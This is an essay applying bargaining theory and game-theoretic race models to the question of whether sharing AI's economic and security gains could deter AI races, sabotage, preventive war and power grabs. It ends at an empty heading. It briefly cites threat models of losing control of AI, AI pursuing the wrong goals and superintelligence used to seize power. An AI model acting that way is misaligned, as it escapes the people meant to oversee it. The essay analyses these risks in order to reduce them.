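# Sharing the gains from AI as a way to prevent races, war and seizures of power

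## Why rivals fight or race, and what could be shared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring great wealth and military strength to the few companies that build it and the governments that host them. Some writers on AI policy argue that these companies and governments should guarantee everyone else a share of the gains. In their view, a state or firm that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to race that rival, sabotage it or strike it first, and an aspiring dictator would find fewer allies among people who already have a secure stake in the new economy. How far this is right depends on why rivals fight even though fighting badly harms them both, which political scientists studied long before anyone applied the question to AI.

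### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) observed that whoever wins a war, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and save the lives and money spent on fighting. A leader's expectation of gain is therefore not enough to explain a war. An explanation must also show what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred. Robert Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war and compares the prize to a pie. Fighting usually destroys some of the pie, so the two sides have less to divide.

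Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 40 percent chance of taking all of it, B has a 60 percent chance, and each side bears costs of 10. War is then worth 30 to A and 50 to B on average, a total of only 80. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 30, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 50, so both do better than war with any division that gives A between 30 and 50. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B), which here is 0.3 to 0.5.

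Relative strength determines where the range lies, and the costs of war determine how wide it is. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could hold out for at least 80, but the range would still be 20 wide and neither side would have a good reason to fight. Fearon's cost terms measure the costs of war relative to what a side would gain by winning, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in the model even if neither would suffer much harm. Sharing the proceeds of AI would therefore widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight, because winning adds less if the loser would receive a good share anyway.

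The result requires three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought particularly strong. First, there must be some true probability that each side would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, leaders must not like gambling with their states, so they would not prefer an even chance at the whole prize to a certain half of it. Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the prize must be divisible finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

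Fearon found three explanations for war that hold up. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating, so talking may not reveal which deals both would accept. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. The third is indivisibility, meaning that some prizes, such as a throne, may have to go entirely to one side. Fearon found this the least convincing explanation, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

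Private information alone can leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's illustration, two players bargain over $100 and can fight for it at a cost of $20 each. If both are sure of winning, both expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. His historical case is the Russo-Japanese War. Before it broke out in 1904, Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in northeast Asia than Russia had about the reformed and largely untested Japanese army. Russia saw no need for concessions. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely say the Japanese government would have compromised. But it could not simply tell the Russians how strong it was, because they had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

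Any negotiation about AI would face a similar problem. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal observes that it is mainly the companies building new models that know what those models can and cannot do. Governments may misjudge their own position, let alone a rival's. A promise to share the gains does not give them the missing information, but it can help indirectly by widening the range of deals both sides would accept. Fearon suggests that miscalculation and bluff are more dangerous when that range is narrow.

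Surprise has the opposite effect, narrowing the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If A has a 50 percent chance of winning when it attacks first but only 30 percent when B does, A needs at least 40 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 60. Only one division satisfies both, and if the attacker's advantage were any larger, none would. Fearon doubted that this alone starts many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that attacking was best whatever the diplomats agreed. First-strike advantages more plausibly make the other causes of war worse.

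### Races, strikes and seizures of power

An AI race is a contest in which rivals accept more danger to develop AI first. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the first company to deploy a new system can capture a market and the first country can gain leverage over others, so both may take more risk than is good for the world. A developer that fears a less careful competitor may cut its safety tests short.

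Fearon's reasoning about war applies fairly well to races. Suppose A and B compete for the same prize of 100 with the same odds of 40 and 60 percent, and their haste creates a one-in-ten chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. Racing is then worth 36 to A and 54 to B. If a slower, joint effort would avoid the accident, any agreement that gives A between 36 and 46 and B the rest is better for both than the race. The obstacles to dividing this surplus are the same three as before: the rivals may hide how far they have got, doubt each other's promises, or suspect that one of them will get the whole prize.

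That last suspicion is strongest where people expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and stay ahead. Ordinary technological leads earn money and then erode, but this kind would last, so a state that saw its rival approaching one might conclude that now was its last good chance to act.

A preventive strike is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, thought that every war between the great powers of Europe from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive one. Fearon accepted that the motive is common but denied that a shift in power is enough to explain a war. While it is still weak, the rising state has every incentive to offer the declining one concessions, now and later, to prevent an attack. But it cannot bind itself to keep making them once it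 is strong.

A power grab is the seizure of control over a state by a small group through illegitimate means. Fearon's model is less useful here because it treats each state as a single actor. He deliberately set aside cases where leaders benefit from a conflict while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice. This division between rulers and ruled is the central problem in a power grab, where the parties to any bargain are the would-be ruler, the people whose help he needs, and everyone else. The group need not come from the government or the army. Segal warns that companies that achieved superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to take power.

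### What could be shared

Dennis and colleagues sort proposals for sharing by the stage of production at which the transfer happens. A leader can share the resources used to build AI, access to the finished systems, or the money those systems bring in.

Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. States could pool computing power in a common facility and admit users by agreed criteria, much as governments pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Computing power suits this purpose because recipients can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application, and because a provider who supplies it over the internet can increase, reduce or withdraw it. But the resources depend on each other, so a country without engineers can do little with a large allotment of chips. Sharing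 development resources also helps a recipient become a competitor more directly than other forms of sharing do, and Dennis and colleagues caution that narrowing the gap between leader and laggard may draw the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Access to systems can mean a subscription to a chatbot, or an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines. It can also mean open weights, where the developer publishes the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The difference matters a lot to the leader, because a developer can monitor an API and shut it off, but nobody can recall weights once they have spread. Poor countries often face a more basic obstacle, since about a third of the world's population has no reliable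 internet connection.

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need. The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019. A company would promise in advance to give away a portion of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The value of such a fund would rise and fall with the industry, so it would presumably have the most to distribute when AI was disrupting other people's livelihoods most.

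Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for these schemes: speeding up growth in poorer countries, letting those countries develop and regulate technology for themselves, and serving the geopolitical interests of the leading states. Sharing to prevent races and wars falls under the third motive, so it has to reach rivals who might otherwise race or attack, rather than the people in need whom a development fund would help. Dennis and colleagues consider that a dominant United States might share with competitor states on restricted terms, to assure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but they expect such programs to meet more political and security difficulties than any others.

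How much a rival would want depends on the difference between benefit sharing and power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others part of what AI produces, whether money, access or resources, without giving them control over decisions. Power sharing gives others a say in, or a veto over, how AI is built and used. A useful test is whether the transfer changes the relative power of giver and recipient. Revenue from AI-driven industries, new medicines and monitored access to last year's model hardly change that balance. A vote on whether to train the next system would change it, as would unmonitored use of the strongest system.

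Sharing benefits is harder to distinguish from sharing power when the benefits are large and permanent. Suppose the United States gave China an irrevocable claim to a large share of all American AI profits. China would have no say over any American laboratory, but it could spend the money on chips, engineers or missiles, and the United States could not stop the payments to punish it for doing so. The size and permanence of such a gift make it reassuring, but they also make it a transfer of power. A leader that offers only small or revocable benefits keeps its advantage, but these may be too little to persuade a serious rival to give up its own AI program.

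### The contest in late 2026

American companies lead, above all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and China is the only other country close to them. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. The gap between their models varies by measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores set earlier by closed American ones, and on December 3 it placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind. On a separate index, the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary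 U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag may grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said its interval between major releases could double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, which a US rule restricted in November. American laboratories have also become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Because part of China's capability comes from leading American models, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

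The leaders in AI currently share it mostly through the market. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October Moonshot's API charged $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $10 per million received. In early November the company published the model's weights for anyone to download, but running them is harder. 问舟 (2026) estimates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that even a compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Those who build AI still make the decisions about it, and Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how it is built, tested and governed. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to establish themselves in chips, energy or data centers.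 Segal doubts that they can catch up if AI begins to speed up its own development, and he notes that the leading companies could cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

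## The case that sharing the gains makes everyone safer

Sharing can prevent a race or a war only if it changes what the losing side expects to get. Dennis and colleagues describe this in terms of the "perceived costs" of losing. A state that can count on money and useful technology from the leader may do better by cutting its own AI spending and collecting its share than by entering a dangerous contest that only one side can win. This requires no goodwill, since each side only has to compare what it would get from each choice.

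### Two equal rivals

Suppose two equally capable developers (companies or states) compete, and the winner gets 100 and the loser 10. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 70 percent. Each developer that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

If both developers are careful, each expects 55, halfway between 100 and 10. A developer that races alone would expect 73 if there were no danger, but a 10 percent chance of disaster reduces this to 65.7. Its careful rival expects 33.3. If both race, the odds are even again but the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so each expects 44. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 44 instead of 55.

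If the winner hands over 35, it keeps 65 and the loser gets 45. Mutual care is still worth 55 to each side, but racing alone is now worth only 53.1. Staying careful against a racer is worth 45.9, more than the 44 from racing too. Each side now does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

| A developer's choice | No sharing, rival careful | No sharing, rival races | Sharing, rival careful | Sharing, rival races |
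|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 55 | 33.3 | 55 | 45.9 |
| Race | 65.7 | 44 | 53.1 | 44 |

The rivals also have to believe the promise. Suppose each thinks that whoever wins will keep it with probability q. Winning is then worth 100 − 35q and losing 10 + 35q, a difference of 90 − 70q. Racing stops being worthwhile once this difference falls to about 30.6, because the extra 20 percent chance of winning then no longer outweighs the extra risk of disaster. So q must be at least 0.85, and at 0.5 the rivals would race again. They would need less trust if the promise were more generous. If the winner offered an equal split, a q of 0.66 would be enough.

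For sharing to prevent a race, each developer must also intend to keep its own promise. Suppose a developer is certain its rival would share but secretly plans to keep everything if it wins itself. It expects 100 from winning and 45 from losing, so it again does better on average by racing than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (75.2 against 72.5) or races (58 against 55.4). Sharing therefore discourages racing partly by insuring the loser and partly by making victory less valuable.

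Much the same reasoning applies to sabotage. Suppose one developer is so far behind that it has only a 20 percent chance of winning, and that it could restore even odds by sabotaging the leader, at a loss of 15 to itself. Sabotage is worth 40 to it with or without sharing, but sharing raises the value of waiting from 28 to 49. With these numbers, the laggard needs to be only about 57 percent confident that the promise to share will be kept for waiting to be the better choice. That figure would be higher if the attack were more effective or did the laggard less harm.

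### Enmity and the risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

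A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and some maximum, µ. When a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level, s, multiplied by e. But it also raises the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has a 1/n chance with n teams. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is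 therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, but the size of the reduction varies widely between versions. The table applies the formulas to two teams with µ = 0.5. At this value, a team can gain more by dropping all its precautions than by being as capable as possible.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.25 |
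|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 42% |

If the teams care only about money, the loser's payoff is 1 − e times the winner's. In the example of the two equal rivals, sharing would cut enmity from 0.9 to about 0.31, and the risk of disaster in the first row of the table would fall from 72 to 19 percent. In the second row, even a large reduction in enmity leaves most of the risk in place. That row is arguably closest to the situation in 2026, since developers know far more about their own unreleased models than about anyone else's.

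More competitors make the problem harder. With enmity still at 0.31, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the no-information case from 19 percent to about 68 percent. Enmity would have to fall to 0.1 to bring the five-team risk to zero. A winner who shares the gains with four losers instead of one also has less to give each of them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Not all of these involve sharing the proceeds of AI, and sharing technology may speed up a race. Money probably cannot remove enmity that comes from ideology or from fear of living under a rival's control. The model also leaves out the worst case, in which teams would prefer a disaster to their rival's victory.

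### Restraint that depends on the rival

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophes such as loss of control over the system, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power conflict.

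A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates no matter what the other does and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

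Abraham and colleagues make recommendations about verification and a shared understanding of the risks, but their formula also shows the effect of a transfer from winner to loser, which would lower A and raise B. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the gain from accelerating alone is 18 without sharing and 4 with it, so sharing would turn the dilemma into a coordination game for any c between 4 and 18.

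In the example, sharing made restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. It could not do so in this model, because the cost c does not grow when a second country accelerates. Once one country has accelerated, the other suffers the cost anyway and might as well compete. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. I think that is probably the more natural assumption.

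If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a careful country still lowers the risk because it sometimes wins. But under either assumption, a country has to judge what its rival is doing, so it needs ways to check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the RAND model, restraint is rational for a country only if c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone and the country expects its rival to hold back.

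Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the interim return to each country when both are careful, and F is the return to one that accelerates alone. Take c to be 10. Without sharing, careful development must earn about 0.9 more per round than racing if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each time, and 8 more if it has a 50 percent chance. With sharing, restraint can survive even if racing earns somewhat more in the interim. A credible transfer thus matters most when AGI is close.

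The outlook is worse when models include sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in its models, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

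### What a share could buy

Policy proposals usually offer a share of the gains in return for something specific. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered the world peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. It proposes a group of states that would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips. The shared benefits would compensate members for what they lose by regulating AI and forgoing dangerous systems.

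The scheme relies on the threat of exclusion as well as the offer of benefits. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing access to both hardware and software. Recipients would have a large say in what they get, which could be cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, help with local adaptation, training or cash. O'Keefe warns against giving them assets such as chips or model weights that they could keep after leaving the agreement. He also expected China to compete with offers that had fewer conditions. That competition has since grown, because a state shut out of the group could now download a Chinese model.

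Most of the intended recipients are countries that could not win a race. Their cooperation is still useful, since a developer could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem in which all states may gain from common safety standards, but each is tempted to ignore them. They say that making access to AI conditional on compliance reduces the temptation. But conditional access does little about the rival most likely to race, and O'Keefe left open whether China could join.

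Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, deals with that rival more directly. He thinks the American government could use sharing strategically, both to build the kind of coalition for safe development that O'Keefe proposes and to secure the American lead, so that the leading project can slow down for safety research and testing. Allies such as Taiwan might receive protection and money in return for chips and stricter export controls. Competitors might receive specialized AI that is mainly useful for defense if they credibly commit to stopping the riskiest development and not stealing American model weights.

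Sharing security with a competitor may be more relevant than sharing income. Justen's examples include better defenses against missiles and biological weapons, help with cybersecurity, and verifiable commitments not to build certain offensive systems. Rivals who do not trust each other already share in some cases. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data on objects in orbit because a satellite collision would harm both.

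In Justen's second use, however, the secure lead that gives the United States time to be careful is also what China would fear. Justen recognizes that China might worry about giving up its program only for the United States to break the agreement and keep full control of the technology. He adds that China might then attack American data centers first. He concludes that ordinary benefits may not be enough to persuade a country to give up its program, and that the United States may have to share power as well.

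Some people who want much stricter limits on AI also see a role for sharing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development. They raise, as a research question, whether mechanisms such as benefit sharing might help countries move from threatening to sabotage each other's projects to a verified agreement.

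### Companies as rivals

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could also be companies, whose leaders do talk about a race. Abraham and colleagues cite Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. A company with a guaranteed claim on a competitor's profits would lose less by spending another three months on safety tests. Such an agreement is also easier to enforce between companies in the same country than between states, because a court can enforce the companies' contract.

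Whether sharing slows a race depends on who receives the money. The Windfall Clause would benefit the public, not a company's competitors. Suppose that the winner in the earlier example gives 35 to the public and the loser still gets 10. If its rival takes care, a company can expect 43.7 from racing and 37.5 from taking care. If its rival races, it can expect 30 from racing and 23.9 from taking care. Racing is the better choice in both cases, so the race continues. The winner would have to give away more than 80 of its 100 before care became the better choice. Such a clause may be a good idea for other reasons, but it does little to slow a race unless the companies value the public benefit.

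The RAND model assumes that each country directs its developers. But even if China and the United States agreed to share the gains, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have reasons to race one another.

### Simulated races

Researchers have no past race to AGI to study, so they have used role-playing games to see how people might behave in one. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The people who ran 43 of these games reported that players of all kinds tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply in the games slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This suggests that a laggard who turned to sabotage might gain only a little time while making the confrontation more dangerous. American companies and political leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons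 but reached agreements involving policy or resources.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of the exercises in which RAND put participants in a crisis meeting led by a simulated US National Security Advisor. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the theory that the difference between winning and losing drives the race. But people inclined to be aggressive may also be more inclined to believe that being first is decisive, in which case a promise to share would not calm them.

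The evidence from these games is suggestive at best. The findings from Intelligence Rising are its facilitators' observations. A proper test would compare otherwise identical games with and without the option for the leader to make a binding offer to share.

### What the argument assumes

Sharing prevents a race only if both sides think racing is dangerous. If each racer in the example added only 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of 10, racing while the other side took care would be worth 56.1 even with the 65–45 split, and mutual care only 55. With no danger, any advantage to the winner would be a reason to race. Sharing works by reducing the reward for haste until the danger outweighs it, so a government that dismisses the danger will not respond.

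The rivals must also care more about how much they get than about whether they get more than the other side. If two states want only to be ahead, each has an expected lead of zero when both are careful. A state that races while the other is careful has a positive expected lead under any split that gives the winner more than the loser, including 65–45. Great powers often compete somewhat like this, because wealth can pay for weapons. The winner would likewise worry about a transfer that the loser could use to overtake it.

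The argument also assumes that the loser would get little without a deal. In the example, if ordinary trade and cheap access to models already gave the loser 57 while the winner kept 100, being careful would be the better choice even without a promise. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread the gains quickly. The argument is therefore strongest where people expect one side to take nearly everything, but that is also where a promise from the winner is hardest to believe.

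Finally, the people who decide must value what they would receive. A payment to a country's treasury or a company's shareholders may mean little to a ruler who fears for his position or a founder who wants to be the one who builds AGI. The same problem arises within a country, where sharing the gains might win over a would-be dictator's supporters but can offer the dictator himself very little.

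## The case for relying on threats, verified limits or resilience instead

A winner has to keep its promise to share after it has won, when nobody may be strong enough to enforce it. Some writers on security therefore look for protection that works before anyone wins. They propose that rivals threaten each other's AI projects, agree on limits that each side can check, or prepare to withstand whatever the other side builds.

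### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the others from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

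Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. It might even overcome their nuclear deterrents, though Fearon doubts this. American promises of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible path to sole possession is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Once that began, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason to object.

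A government that expected its rivals to disable such a project would gain little by starting it, so MAIM discourages attempts to win a race, whereas sharing makes losing one less bad. MAIM also avoids the main weakness of a promise to share, because rivals act while they are still strong enough to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that rivals could disable a project, since the most advanced AI development depends on large, expensive facilities that would take a long time to protect.

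Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the sabotage comes before any attack, so the deterrent can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. To keep sabotage from leading to war, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance which activities would provoke a response, try mild measures before severe ones, avoid fortifying their AI projects, and let each other inspect them. They think states would need a strong reason to accept inspections, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. MAIM would only have to last some years, until inspections could support a more stable arrangement.

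### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that governments could say what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so a developer could take many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a recognizable line and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the country's power grid. But unlike an attack on a power grid, the automation of research is a matter of degree, so two governments could agree that full automation was unacceptable and still disagree about whether a project with a few human supervisors had reached it.

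Governments would also have to notice when a rival crossed the line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier lines with more room for error. MAIM would then depend on the inspections it is supposed to bring about.

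It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It restates objections from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a response to the original proposal by three RAND researchers. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim might retaliate. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

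Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can start small, and that no great power would stay passive while a rival threatened its survival. The second point depends on how strongly a great power believes that falling behind would be fatal. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that governments will be too unsure of this to risk a war over it.

Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state that halts its AI program loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the program, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a determined state spend money on protection and push it toward less provocative methods. That may be true, but then the threat would only slow such a state down.

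The gravest objection to MAIM is that it might cause the war it is meant to prevent. If neither side can tell when a rival's program has become dangerous, each will grow more suspicious of the other, and Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. This would give one side a reason to speed up its research and the other a reason to strike sooner.

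Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that discussion and gradual escalation would reduce them. Root's models give their argument some support, since mutual sabotage dominates even when neither side can strike preemptively. But adding preemptive strikes to the models makes the rivalry less stable.

### Limits that rivals can check

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that dangers shared by rivals make a race to superintelligence self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, the premise behind calls for an American race, which is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that if it is that powerful, rivals have reason to attack before it is finished, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the winner as well. Even if the winner kept control,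 the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for a coordination game like the one in the RAND model. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, so even unreliable inspections would be enough.

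However, much depends on giving the state left behind a payoff of 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If that payoff were −50, a state would have to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Sharing could make inspections more effective. If a guaranteed share raised the payoff from −50 to −20, the state would need to be only 72 percent sure.

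They also show how a well-informed state could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the United States considers losing control and a Chinese superintelligence equally bad, it will go ahead. To change that decision, inspections would have to convince it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 percent.

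Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could do this. Arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is an especially hard case because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both sectors rely on it heavily. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to need data centers too large to hide, which inspectors could monitor without learning much about other military systems. They admit that this would change if developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

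In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would serve each state's own interests. In their model, a state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both sides lose C if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In one version of the model, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the two are evenly matched, and from 10 to 33 percent if it is far behind.

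The table applies their formulas to that version and gives the lowest value of C at which a state would pause if it expected its rival to pause too.

| What a safe loser gets | Two equal rivals | Laggard with a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

If the winner takes everything, equal rivals will keep to a moratorium only if each thinks that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the loser would get half as much as the winner, that threshold falls to 0.3 times. Sharing can therefore support a moratorium as well as substitute for one. It is especially useful for persuading the laggard, which has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses.

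By contrast, an equal rival that knew the other was racing would pause only if C were at least 8.9 with no sharing, or 3.9 if the loser got half. A pause is easier to sustain when rivals are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the 1.6 to about 0.8, so rivals may find it harder to stop once they are confident they know how to build it.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, researchers' public warnings and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh the danger against the prospect of winning. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, but a loser might later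 build its own and create the same risk again.

### Preparing to come second

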